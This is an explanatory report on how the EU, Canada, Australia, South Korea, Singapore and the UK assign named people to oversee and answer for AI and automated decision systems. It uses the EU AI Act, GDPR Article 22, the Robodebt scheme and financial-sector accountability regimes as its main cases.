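Some deployers must put their oversight arrangements in writing before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires this, as part of a fundamental rights impact assessment, from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring is therefore covered, but a private manufacturer that uses AI to choose job applicants generally is not.

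The assessment must identify who could be harmed and how, what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, and how it will implement human oversight. The deployer then sends the results to the regulator. This assessment is the closest the Act comes to the British statement of responsibilities, but the deployer only has to describe its oversight arrangement and does not have to name anyone. A description such as "Two trained loan officers review every refusal" might well be enough.

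The European Commission published a draft form for these assessments on 16 November 2026. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the form follows the structure of Article 27, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, so the Commission could make the assessments much more informative with a short question asking for the job title of whoever can switch the system off.

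### What the Act leaves open

In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is, and says that many companies give the job to someone they already had. Some are senior staff whom the company let go and then rehired as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune offers no data on how common this is, but the complaint about the law is accurate, because Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

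The bank could choose a loan officer or a head of department. Article 14 lists tasks that suit each of them. A loan officer is well placed to reverse a single refusal, and a department head to notice that refusals have doubled and stop the software. Both articles refer to overseers in the plural, so the bank could appoint both and divide the tasks between them. That is probably the best arrangement for any system that makes many decisions, provided each person knows which tasks are theirs.

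Apart from the biometric rule, the Act does not set a number of overseers. A bank that makes 50,000 lending decisions a year could assign one person to oversee them all, which would mean more than 200 each working day. A regulator who thought one person was too few would have to rely on the Act's words "necessary support" or on any requirements in the supplier's instructions.

Article 26 also doesn't require the bank to record an overseer's name. Biometric identification systems are again the exception, because Article 12 requires their logs to identify the people who verified the results. Other deployers will probably keep names anyway, since proving that overseers had training is hard without a list of who attended.

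The Act gives rejected borrowers no right to learn the overseer's name. The bank must tell them that it is using a high-risk system, and Articles 85 and 86, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, let them complain to the regulator and demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Privacy law is unlikely to help them much. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU Court of Justice held that customers are not normally entitled to learn which employees looked at their data. Withholding names is defensible, because loan officers should not have to deal with angry applicants at home, but it means that only the bank and its regulators can find out whether the overseer exists.

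It is also unclear whether an overseer must be able to halt the whole system or only to set aside one output. Article 14 mentions both powers, so an overseer who lacks either arguably lacks the "necessary authority". But Article 14 regulates what the provider builds. The bank could receive software with a working stop button and reserve the button for its head of IT, citing its freedom to organise its own resources. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" also suggests that not every overseer needs every power.

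The most plausible reading is that at least one overseer must be allowed to halt the system. Otherwise, the provider would have built a stop button for people who aren't allowed to use it. But no court has ruled on this, and a bank could reasonably argue that it complied if its loan officers could override individual refusals but only its board could suspend the software.

### Who pays for a failure

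The fines apply to organisations. A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €8 billion, the maximum is €240 million. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a recruitment agency with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. Providers face the same limits if they supply a system that people cannot properly oversee. Giving a regulator misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

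Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies. A welfare office that assigns an untrained overseer might therefore face a fine in one country but not in another. Article 27, which requires the impact assessment, is not on the list of provisions that carry the €15 million maximum, so any penalty for skipping the assessment will depend on national rules.

The Act sets no fines for overseers in that role. A self-employed recruiter who uses a high-risk system would be both deployer and overseer, but could be fined only as the deployer. This is nearly the opposite of the British approach, in which regulators can penalise both the firm and the individual. The EU's approach seems fair to a loan officer who did not choose the software, the workload or the targets, but the Act itself gives the executive who chose them no personal reason to be cautious.

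Overseers can still face consequences under national law. An employer may be able to discipline or dismiss someone who approved refusals without reading them, and civil servants are subject to disciplinary codes. Financial liability is usually limited. In German labour courts, for example, employees generally don't have to compensate their employer for slight negligence, and the two share the loss when the negligence is ordinary. When a German official harms someone while carrying out official duties, the state generally pays, and it can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

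Member states can also make the overseer's job safer. The Act allows them to keep or introduce rules that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and it allows collective agreements to do the same. A trade union could negotiate a minimum time for each review, or a promise that nobody will lose a bonus for halting the software in good faith. Overseers may need that promise more than people who report breaches of the Act, because EU whistleblower rules protect those who report a breach, and an overseer who only stops a system has not reported one.

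### The postponed timetable

EU lawmakers set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but postponed it through the Digital Omnibus because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still developing the rest.

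The new dates depend on the type of system. The first row shows areas from Annex III of the Act, as listed by the law firm Arthur Cox. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the date for the EU's own large databases.

| Type of system | When the duties on overseers begin |
|---|---|
| Systems used in areas such as employment, education, essential services, policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
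| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Components of certain large EU databases | 31 December 2030 |

The exemption for older systems depends on when the provider first put that type and model on the market, not on when a particular customer bought it. If a supplier sells its lending software to one bank in November 2027, another bank that buys the same version in 2029 would apparently have no duty under the Act to assign an overseer. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards. Most AI products change often, which should limit the effect, but lawmakers did not specify how large a change must be to count as significant.

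The Omnibus also moved industrial machinery to separate rules. The Commission must add the Act's design requirements for high-risk AI, including those on human oversight, to EU machinery law by August 2028, but it does not have to add Article 26. The manufacturer of an AI-controlled press will therefore have to design it so that people can oversee it, but the AI Act will not require the factory that buys the press to assign anyone to do so. Ordinary workplace safety law still applies.

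### What the Commission's guidelines add

The Commission has so far given little help with choosing an overseer. In May 2026, after missing a 2 February deadline, it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that comments closed on 23 June and that it was unclear when a final version would appear.

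Under the Commission's draft, which Data Protection Report quotes, having a person involved "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk. A bank therefore cannot avoid the high-risk label by having a loan officer make the final decision. In the EU, the duty to add a person follows from that label. American agencies have more leeway, because an official can argue that the software's output was not a principal basis for the decision.

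The Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidance, but set no date. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers among those the Commission planned to develop during 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has produced a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, which runs to more than 30 pages. But Article 14 covers how suppliers should design for oversight, so a bank is still waiting for guidance on whom to appoint.

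### The privacy rule that already applies

European banks already have a legal reason to involve a person in lending decisions. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

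*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the word "solely" has long been a concern. If any human involvement were enough, a bank could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". EU data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidance they revised in 2018. They said that the involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Authority and competence, two of the four qualities in Article 26(2) of the AI Act, appeared in this privacy guidance years earlier.

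The EU Court of Justice first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for someone known as OQ, and the lender refused the loan. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that only the lender had made a decision.

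The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise nobody would have to answer for the score, since the agency would say it had only supplied a number and the lender would not know how the number was produced. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

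The ruling means that the decision to refuse a loan may already have been made before a person signs the refusal. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The EU Court did not say how often a lender must depart from the score to avoid "drawing strongly" on it. Any such figure would be a poor test, because careful reviewers will usually agree with a score that is usually right. A better test would be to give loan officers some files with deliberately wrong scores and count how many they correct.

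| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Use of a high-risk AI system |
| Effect of involving a person | Takes the decision outside the rule, if the involvement is meaningful | Does not change the system's classification |
| What the person must be able to do | Consider the case and change the decision | Understand the system, override its output and, for at least some overseers, probably halt it |
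| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher for larger firms |

A bank can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, or the reverse. If a loan officer reads every file and freely overrules the software, Article 22 may not apply, but the officer may still fall short as an overseer under the AI Act if they don't know the software's error rates and can't stop it. A risk manager who monitors the software closely and can switch it off may be an excellent overseer under the AI Act, but if nobody looks at individual applications, the refusals are still solely automated. The bank then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let rejected applicants ask for a person to intervene and have someone available to do so.

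## Named executives and officials in other countries

Several countries outside Britain, the United States and the EU also make organisations name people to answer for automated systems. Their schemes have much in common with those already described, but each differs in some way. In Canada, the riskier a government system is, the more senior the official who must approve it. The Australian government has begun to name an owner for each use of AI, and under an Australian law on financial firms, executives can lose their bonuses but are not fined. South Korea checks firms' lists of responsibilities for gaps and overlaps, and Singapore relies on non-binding guidelines.

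### How Canada chooses the approver

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, makes one official responsible for each system that a federal department uses to make or support decisions about people. That official is the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, unless the head of the department names someone else. An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant who normally reports to the department's top official, the deputy head.

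This resembles the British practice of naming whoever runs the business, but Canada adds a calculation that determines who must approve the system. Before a department puts software into use, its staff fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system falls under.

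| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who approves the system | Can it decide without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Nobody in the 2023 directive; the assistant deputy minister under a 2024 proposal | Yes |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | As for Level I | Yes |
| III | 51–75% | High | Deputy head | No |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers | No |

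The approvals for Levels III and IV come from the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. That version required no approval at the two lower levels, and an assessment published by Public Services and Procurement Canada lists the approval needed as "None". In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed requiring the assistant deputy minister to approve Level I and II systems, with no change to the approvals for higher levels. It also proposed that this official approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch.

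The government has since amended the directive. The Secretariat's guidance of May 2026 refers to a duty to "review, approve and update" published assessments, which matches part of the 2024 proposals. Apparently, then, an official must approve the assessment even for a Level I system. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting American AI risk guidance to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

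Good safeguards can lower the rank of the official who must approve a system. Suppose software that sorts applications for a housing grant scores 90 points for risk, or 53%. That puts it at Level III, which requires the deputy head's approval. But if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points (62 out of 77), the department deducts 15% from the risk score, which brings it down to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system to Level II. This deduction gives the programme's staff a reason to build safeguards early, but also to overstate weak ones.

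The Secretariat tells staff to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because not knowing earns no points, but for questions about risk it lowers the risk score. A team that has never found out how a supplier's model works could therefore get a lower impact level, and a more junior approver, than a team that investigated and found a problem.

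Level IV has a different weakness. A committee of ministers approves the project instead of one person, so nobody has to defend the approval alone. However, ministers can refuse a project that a deputy head might not dare to refuse, and the assistant deputy minister still answers for the testing and monitoring. Few systems are likely to reach Level IV, because a department with strong safeguards would need about 151 of the 169 risk points.

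The directive is harder to avoid than the American rules on high-impact AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers even software that only gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary. A Canadian official therefore can't avoid it by arguing, as an American official can, that software was not a principal basis for a decision. Exceptions are also harder to get, because the assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must both support a request before a central review board considers it, whereas an American Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard within the agency. The directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the tax agency, the armed forces or national security systems.

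Canada also tells the public more about who is responsible than the EU or the United States does. The questionnaire asks for the name of the assistant deputy minister, and the department must publish the final results online. A rejected applicant should therefore be able to find the name of a senior official responsible for the software. The directive does not create a fine for that official. The 2023 version leaves consequences to the Treasury Board and to a general framework for civil servants, under which the penalties are disciplinary.

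### An owner for each use in Australia

The Australian government started with a broader role. InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported that agencies would have 90 days from 1 September 2024 to nominate "accountable officials" for AI. Under the *Standard for accountability* from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), these officials answer for how their agency carries out the government's AI policy, notify the DTA of new high-risk uses, and act as a contact point for the rest of government.

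A conscientious official could do all of this without ever approving or stopping an AI system. In an earlier version of the standard, the Digital Transformation Agency advised that accountable officials should have "authority and influence", but it meant enough authority to put the policy into effect, not control over particular software. It also let agencies split the role among several people or give it to a committee chair.

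The second version of the policy took effect on 15 December 2025, with later start dates for some of the new duties. According to ACS (2025), the professional body for Australia's technology workers, agencies must also designate an "accountable use-case owner" for their uses of AI and keep an internal register of those uses. An agency with many AI systems can no longer rely on one official with a general knowledge of them. It needs someone accountable for each use, such as a chatbot or software that flags suspicious claims, and these may be different people.

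The owner of a single system is more likely to know when it goes wrong, but may be too junior to stop it. While a pilot assurance scheme was running, the Digital Transformation Agency described an arrangement that made the owner of the IT system and an executive sponsor "together responsible" for the safety of each use of AI and for monitoring it. Both reported to the agency's executive board. This sensibly paired technical knowledge with seniority, but if a system failed, each could say that the other should have acted.

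The register is for internal use, so the public may never learn who the owner is. The policy sets no personal penalty of its own, so an owner who neglects the job faces only the ordinary rules of public service employment. The policy does not cover defence and intelligence bodies.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody takes responsibility for whether an automated system is lawful. Between 2015 and 2019, the government scheme used tax records to look for people who had received too much welfare. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave only annual totals. The scheme often divided the annual figure by 26, as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

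Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Under the scheme, the department would treat the student as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, and would demand money back unless the student proved otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years before. Before the scheme, staff checked many such discrepancies by hand and contacted employers when necessary. No law allowed the department to establish a debt from averaged income alone.

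The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million more. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 the welfare agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. ACOSS (2026), which represents community welfare organisations, described people who sold assets or borrowed to pay debts they did not owe, and others who lost loved ones.

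A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It traced the failure to a gap between two departments. The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. An early briefing to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, indicated that the scheme might need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

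The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected this finding. The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that she later did nothing of substance when information indicated that the scheme was illegal.

Other people had chances to stop the scheme. Frontline staff complained that it was raising false debts. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt, and the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme that year but did not establish that it was unlawful. In 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that the practice was unlawful,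 and officials left it as a draft. The government ended the practice only in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser concluded that it had no legal basis.

Each department involved in Robodebt had a named head and minister, and Campbell led first one department and then the other. But nobody had to confirm, before launch and at regular intervals, that the scheme's method of calculating debts was lawful. Someone with that duty would have had to ask for the 2014 advice or explain why not. Canada's directive comes close to creating such a duty by requiring the responsible official to consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage.

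A named owner would have made little difference if that person was willing to deceive others. On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, gives the details in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers at Social Services as they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

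The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reported that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. The commission made no recommendations and referred no one for criminal prosecution.

This outcome came slowly and was narrow. In June 2024, the anti-corruption commission refused to investigate. It said that it could not impose sanctions itself and that the Royal Commission had already explored the conduct fully (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It reversed that decision only after the official who oversees it found that its handling could be perceived as biased. Its eventual findings against Withnell and Wilson concerned deception.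 Because it was looking for corruption, it had no reason to decide whether someone had merely run an unlawful system carelessly, which is the more likely failing in a case about AI.

In September 2024, the public service's disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and another former department head, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those still in the public service faced penalties such as fines and demotion. The inquiry could not punish those who had left, so the delay protected some of the most senior people. Britain's regulators, by contrast, can fine a senior manager who has already left, as they did with TSB's former chief information officer.

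Australia's AI policy might not cover a scheme like Robodebt today, because the arithmetic was so simple. The policy uses an international definition of AI, under which a system infers how to produce its outputs, and dividing by 26 hardly meets that definition. Canada's directive covers simple rules as well as machine learning if they replace or assist human judgement. It should apply to Robodebt, which replaced an officer's judgement about when a person earned the money. However, the directive excludes software that only automates calculations, and an official might have described Robodebt that way.

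### Bonuses, maps and guidelines in finance

Asia Business Daily reports that South Korea's financial authorities decided to adopt the British method of mapping executives' responsibilities, and that Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia had introduced similar systems. These systems differ mainly in the penalties executives face.

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension fund trustees since March 2025. Firms register their directors and their most senior executives as "accountable persons" with two regulators. These people must act with due skill and take reasonable steps to prevent certain serious failures. The regime does not mention AI, so responsibility for a bank's lending software would fall to existing executives, much as it does in Britain.

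Australia departs from the British design in its penalty. A firm must generally hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay, such as bonuses, for at least four years, and must reduce that pay if the person breaches the obligations. An executive with an annual bonus of A$500,000 would have A$200,000 withheld each year, and could have A$800,000 at stake after four years. That is far more than the £81,620 fine in the TSB case. The regulators can also disqualify people from these posts, but they cannot seek a fine from an executive merely for breaching the accountability obligations. An earlier proposal would have given them that power.

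Deferred pay could work well for AI, because a model may harm customers for years before anyone notices, and the money is still unpaid when they do. The firm can also act without waiting for a regulator to win a case. However, the firm first decides whether to cut the pay, and it may have pressed the executive to launch the software quickly. It may prefer to conclude that the executive acted reasonably, particularly if a pay cut would look like an admission of fault to customers who are suing. The threat is also weak for executives with small bonuses, because the deferral rule does not apply if the deferred amount would be under A$50,000.

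South Korean law required financial firms to have internal control standards. In 2022 the Supreme Court sided with the head of a banking group whom regulators had punished over the sale of risky investments, ruling that the law punished failing to create the standards but not failing to follow them. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Company Executives to be Subject to Enhanced Internal Control Management Responsibilities* (2023) acknowledged that firms had often treated internal controls as a "perfunctory and procedural matter".

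The amended law, which took effect in July 2024, requires each firm to submit a "responsibilities map" to the financial supervisor, assigning duties to individual executives. According to the Financial Services Commission, once a firm has submitted its map, its chief executive and other executives have a personal duty to oversee internal controls in their areas and may face sanctions if they neglect it. Banks submitted their maps first, and large brokers and insurers followed by July 2025. Smaller brokers and insurers, along with the larger savings banks and credit companies, had until 2 July 2026.

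Chambers and Partners' *Status of responsibilities map pilot program for financial investment companies and insurers* explains that firms can also face sanctions if their maps contain overlaps or omissions. This addresses the case where three British executives could each have some connection to a faulty lending model. But a ban on overlap does not require firms to be specific. According to the same article, a 2024 business report described some executives' work only as "overall management", which gives an investigator almost no information.

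Sanctions for Korean executives range from a caution to suspension or a demand for dismissal, and a formal reprimand can bar someone from executive posts for three years. For an ambitious executive, that bar could easily be worse than a fine. A Korean official quoted by Asia Business Daily said the regulator would decide on sanctions by asking whether the person had made enough effort to prevent the incident. This is close to Britain's "reasonable steps" test.

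The maps do not need a separate entry for AI. In December 2025, Asia Business Daily's *The Era of Artificial Intelligence Brings Greater Legal and Ethical Responsibilities* asked whether "AI accountability charts" would follow. The regulator gave only a partial answer in June 2026, when it revised its guidelines for financial firms to make human accountability for AI decisions a formal expectation. Libatique's *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* reports that the guidelines are self-regulatory for now, though the regulator is considering binding rules. An executive who ignores them might still be sanctioned under the older law if the AI's failure was also a failure of internal control.

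Singapore also keeps AI and personal accountability in separate documents, and neither is legally binding. Under its Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, in effect since September 2021, financial firms should identify the senior managers responsible for core functions and make their duties clear. The guidelines do not address AI specifically. The central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, consulted on separate AI guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' summary of the draft, the board and senior management should maintain effective oversight of AI risks. Because this assigns oversight to groups, a firm would need the older guidelines to work out which manager is responsible for which system.

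Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that the Monetary Authority issued the final AI guidelines on 7 October 2026. The expectations on oversight and risk management apply from October 2027, and those on testing and controlling systems throughout their use apply from October 2028. Boards will therefore have to oversee AI for a year before the detailed controls apply, and may have little evidence to review during that time.

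A firm that disregards either set of guidelines risks a worse assessment from its supervisor, but its manager has not broken a law. The Monetary Authority can still ban individuals from the industry for serious misconduct under separate legislation. Guidelines are easier to revise than laws as AI changes, and a regulator that supervises firms closely may not need to threaten individuals with penalties. But a manager choosing between a profitable launch and another month of testing has less to fear in Singapore than in South Korea or Australia.

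Of these bodies, only Canada's government has rules that are likely to show the public which official is accountable for a particular system.

| Scheme | Who is named | Level | Is the name public? | Personal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | Official responsible for each system | Usually assistant deputy minister; higher approval for riskier systems | Should appear in the published assessment | Civil service discipline |
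| Australian government policy | Accountable officials and owners of individual uses | Varies by agency | Not necessarily; the register of uses is internal | No special penalty; ordinary employment rules |
| Australian financial regime | Accountable persons | Directors and most senior executives | Regulators hold a register | Loss of deferred pay, disqualification |
| South Korean responsibilities maps | Executives, by area of work | Chief executive and other executives | The map goes to the supervisor | From a caution to suspension or a demand for dismissal |
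| Singaporean guidelines | Senior managers, by core function | Senior management | The guidelines do not depend on publication | None directly; bans possible under separate law |

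## Bought-in and autonomous AI

A named person can lose control of an AI system in two ways. The model may belong to a supplier, which decides what its customers can see and when the model changes. Or the system may act without approval and make far more decisions than anyone could review. An online lender that rents a model and lets it grant small loans by itself has both problems, and its head of lending still has to answer for the results.

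### What the supplier keeps

British financial firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems from outside suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. The figures come from the latest Bank of England and FCA survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and on contracts.

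That last figure covers both firms that hold only a reassuring letter from a supplier and firms whose contracts let them test whatever they like. These firms are in very different positions, so the figure may be less alarming than it looks after the TSB case, in which the PRA fined an executive who had accepted a supplier's word.

| What the supplier usually controls | Why it matters to the head of lending | Partial substitute |
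|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nobody at the lender can check whether the data left out some kinds of borrower | Tests on the lender's own past applications, with separate results for each group |
| Weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output | Nobody at the lender can inspect or repair the model | Audit rights, and the lender's own rules around the model |
| Timing of updates | The model in use may not be the one the lender approved | Contract terms on notice, fixed versions and a return to the old version |
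| Whether to go on selling the model | The lender may have to replace it at short notice | An exit plan, with a replacement that staff have already tried |

Testing is the most dependable of these substitutes because it needs the least cooperation from the supplier. The lender can run 5,000 old applications through the model and compare the results with whether the borrowers repaid, although it won't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Audit rights are often weaker than they sound. An auditor may confirm that the supplier keeps its servers secure but learn nothing about how the model treats self-employed people. The lender also has to negotiate those rights, and a small firm has little to offer a very large supplier in return.

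A lender can avoid some of this by using an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to run on their own computers. The lender then decides when to change versions. It still won't know much about the training data, and its head of lending won't be able to work out from the weights why the model refused somebody. There may also be no supplier to call when something breaks.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to give some of this information to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Elsewhere, access to most of it depends on what the buyer asked for before signing the contract.

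### What American agencies must put in their contracts

The US government has written many of these substitutes into its purchasing rules. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of OMB known as M-25-22, sets out what federal agencies must do when they buy AI. It applies to contracts for which agencies invited bids on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with some AI in them, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

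The rules on testing are the strongest part. A contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the supplier must give it enough access and time to do so. For its own evaluations, the agency must choose data that resembles what the system handles in practice and keep it hidden from the supplier, so that the supplier cannot easily tune its model to the test. An agency may let the supplier do the testing instead, but it must oversee the testing closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

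Contracts also can't stop an agency from sharing test results internally. Otherwise, a Chief AI Officer might have to decide on a waiver without seeing results that the purchasing team had promised not to share.

Vought was less demanding about updates. Agencies are only "encouraged" to make suppliers meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new AI features. An agency that tests every quarter and has no right to notice could use a worse version for almost three months before finding out.

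Contracts must include protections against dependence on one supplier, such as help with handing over to a successor, data and models in a form that others can use, and rights to any code or models the supplier produces under the contract. Where practicable, agencies should also decide in advance what would make them retire a system. A CAIO's threat to stop using a product is more convincing if the agency could manage without it.

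The CAIO may not take part when the agency negotiates a contract. M-25-22 tells agencies to assemble a team for each purchase and suggests experts in fields such as procurement, cybersecurity, civil rights and budgeting, but it does not mention the CAIO. An agency would be wise to add the CAIO to the team, because the contract will determine much of what the CAIO can later see and change.

### Suppliers that Britain regulates directly

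Contracts work badly when thousands of firms depend on the same few suppliers. For example, no head of lending could have prevented the October 2025 cloud outage, which Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes as affecting numerous financial firms at once.

The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee the important services the supplier provides to financial firms. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the regulators can require the supplier to rehearse failures, assess itself, submit to expert reviews, and report incidents to both them and the firms affected.

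The first four critical third party designations took effect on 13 July 2026. *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (FCA, 2026) lists them as the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The nine suppliers therefore include the big cloud companies but no company that mainly develops AI models. Google and Microsoft do sell AI models, but the regulators oversee only specific services from these companies.

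For the head of lending, the main benefit is better information during an outage, because the regime is about keeping services running. If a model stays online but wrongly refuses applicants, that remains largely the lender's problem, and the FCA has said explicitly that firms must still check and manage their own suppliers. Designation is also not authorisation, so the supplier's executives do not become senior managers whom the FCA can fine under the SM&CR.

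### Five roles for the human

The second way of losing control depends more on what the organisation lets the model do than on who owns it. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, who was about to leave the regulator, to review how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The resulting report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, July 2026), describes five roles a person can have in relation to an AI system. The role names refer to the person, so a "consultant" is a human whom the AI consults.

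| Human role | Division of work | Example in a financial firm | Mills's view of the senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | An analyst asks for a summary of a customer's file | Works effectively |
| Collaborator | They plan and act together | An investigator and the AI build a money-laundering case | Works effectively |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the human guides or decides | The AI recommends business loans and underwriters help with unusual ones | Works effectively, but the human may need to challenge the AI |
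| Approver | The AI prepares an action and the human authorises it | The AI drafts a report of suspicious activity and an analyst approves it | Becomes more complicated |
| Observer | The AI acts within limits and the human monitors | The AI resolves customers' requests and staff review quality and complaints | Comes under pressure |

In Mills's account, it remains clear who the accountable senior manager is in the last two roles, but that person finds it harder to control the AI and to prove having done so. Models are opaque, and their performance can drift as customers and products change. Several systems from different companies may contribute to one decision, and suppliers can alter theirs at any time. After a failure, the regulator might struggle to work out who was really responsible, or whether anyone had meaningful control.

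Mills received 140 written submissions. No firm argued for a different model of accountability, but respondents wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps when AI does more by itself. Mills agreed, and thought that better testing tools and less opaque models might help. The law firm Skadden notes that the review also did not recommend a new senior management function. In *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, Kirk, Toms and colleagues say that merely asserting that a person is "in the loop" is unlikely to satisfy the regime. They advise firms to write down what that person is supposed to do and when they can step in.

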